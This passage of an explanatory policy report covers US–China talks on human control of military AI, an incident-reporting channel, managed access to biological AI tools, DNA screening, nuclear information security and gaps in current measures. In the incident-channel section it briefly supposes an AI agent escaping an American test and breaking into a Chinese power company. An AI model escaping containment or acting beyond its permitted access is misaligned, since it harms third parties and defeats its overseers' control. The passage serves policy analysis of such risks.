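| Resolution 80/23 | Control and oversight of the whole command system | Yes, but it isn't binding |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in the US account | Involvement in any military decision AI makes | It depends on what "involved" means |

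Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", because few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war anyway. He also doubts that it would hold once a full-scale nuclear war had begun, because he sees some logic in then letting AI find and destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible.

Even an easy promise has some value. It rules out the worst design and gives China and the United States, which disagree about much else, agreed wording that later talks can build on. The French and British wording is stronger. If China and the United States adopted it, a government that replaced its warning officers with a classifier would have to explain why it hadn't broken its promise.

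### The US–China talks since September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start an AI dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

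After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced a broader understanding on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says they agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". That account describes a proposal from Xi rather than an agreement, so a joint text would be better evidence than either account.

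The incident channel may be the most useful part. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might assume the US government had sent it. US officials could use the channel to quickly correct that mistake. In *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) argues that the two countries can share incident reports and tests without adopting the same laws, and compares this to US–Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety.

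A government could use the channel to lie about a deliberate attack, but the lie would work only until investigators traced what the agent had done. After that, nobody would believe the government's next message. A government that expects to need the channel in a real emergency therefore has a good reason not to lie over it.

### Access to biological design tools

Governments and companies can also act without a summit. One option is managed access, in which the developer of a biological design tool decides who can use it according to how dangerous it is. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* combines risk levels, tiers of access and checks that users are legitimate. For example, a developer might publish a tool that predicts the shape of ordinary proteins but offer one trained on dangerous viruses only to researchers whose institution vouches for them.

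The main objection is that a state's weapons team can pass the check. Its members may work at a real institute, publish real papers and have a government that will vouch for them. Managed access is therefore a much better defence against terrorist groups than against states. Meanwhile, researchers at small universities or in poorer countries may struggle to prove they are harmless. Supporters of managed access can reply that only the riskiest tools need strict checks, and that a developer who keeps a tool on its own servers can see how people use it and cut them off. The developer can no longer do either once anyone can download the tool.

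### DNA screening rules

DNA screening works at a later stage, when someone orders physical DNA. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. In May 2025, Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. His administration's AI plan that July again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

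A rule tied to research funding leaves a gap, since a supplier with no federally funded customers can skip screening, and a buyer with bad intentions can seek out such a supplier. Wittmann and colleagues' experiment showed that AI-redesigned proteins can also get past outdated screening software. A law that covers every supplier and requires regular software updates would address both problems. It would not affect government laboratories that make their own DNA, but it would close the easiest route for everyone else.

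### Information about nuclear facilities

Nuclear operators can protect the information that would help an attacker plan. States that have joined the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 2016, accept the principle that they should keep such information confidential. AI can piece together sensitive details from public documents, so an operator could use a model to search everything public about its own plant and see what an outsider could work out.

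Operators can't withdraw documents that are already online, but they can change some of what those documents describe, such as camera positions, patrols and access systems, and keep the new details private. Withholding documents also takes away one way for residents to check whether the plant is safe, which is a harder objection to answer. A government could let independent engineers with security clearance read the full documents, but residents would have to trust those engineers.

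### A six-month pilot on nuclear security

Stephen Herzog has proposed a modest first project for the United States and China. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the two countries would spend six months testing whether AI can improve the protection of civilian nuclear materials and facilities against theft, sabotage and terrorism. Both want to keep plutonium away from terrorists, and the project would not require them to discuss their weapons.

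The United States and China have worked together on nuclear security before. Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a training centre near Beijing that they built under a 2011 agreement. It opened in 2016, and China runs it.

The most serious objection is that a tool that finds weaknesses in a plant's defences would show each country where the other is vulnerable. The two sides could avoid much of this by testing on a mock facility, perhaps at the training centre itself. If they still worried about sharing advanced AI, they could use an ordinary open-weight model that both already have. The exercise would show whether American and Chinese specialists can agree on how to test an AI system, which they would have to do before any more ambitious agreement, though it would teach them little about nuclear crises.

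### Which risks no present measure reaches

None of these measures limits AI that finds hidden missiles. A promise of human control doesn't help, because a human can still order a disarming strike based on what the software found. The second Asilomar principle would apply, but rivals couldn't check whether a government was following it.

AI in conventional war is another gap, and Ford considers it potentially more dangerous than AI in nuclear command. Software that picks the most useful targets in a conventional war might choose a communications centre that also carries nuclear orders. The country under attack could then think a nuclear strike had begun. Ford cites a report that Project Maven, a US military targeting system, lets an operator approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. The operator is still "involved", as Trump and Xi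 reportedly want, but may not have time to check whether a target also carries nuclear orders.

No measure restrains a government weapons laboratory that runs AI on its own computers. The government doesn't need an AI company's permission or a commercial DNA supplier. International inspectors may notice missing uranium, but they have no routine way to detect a better warhead design or a pathogen design stored on a computer.
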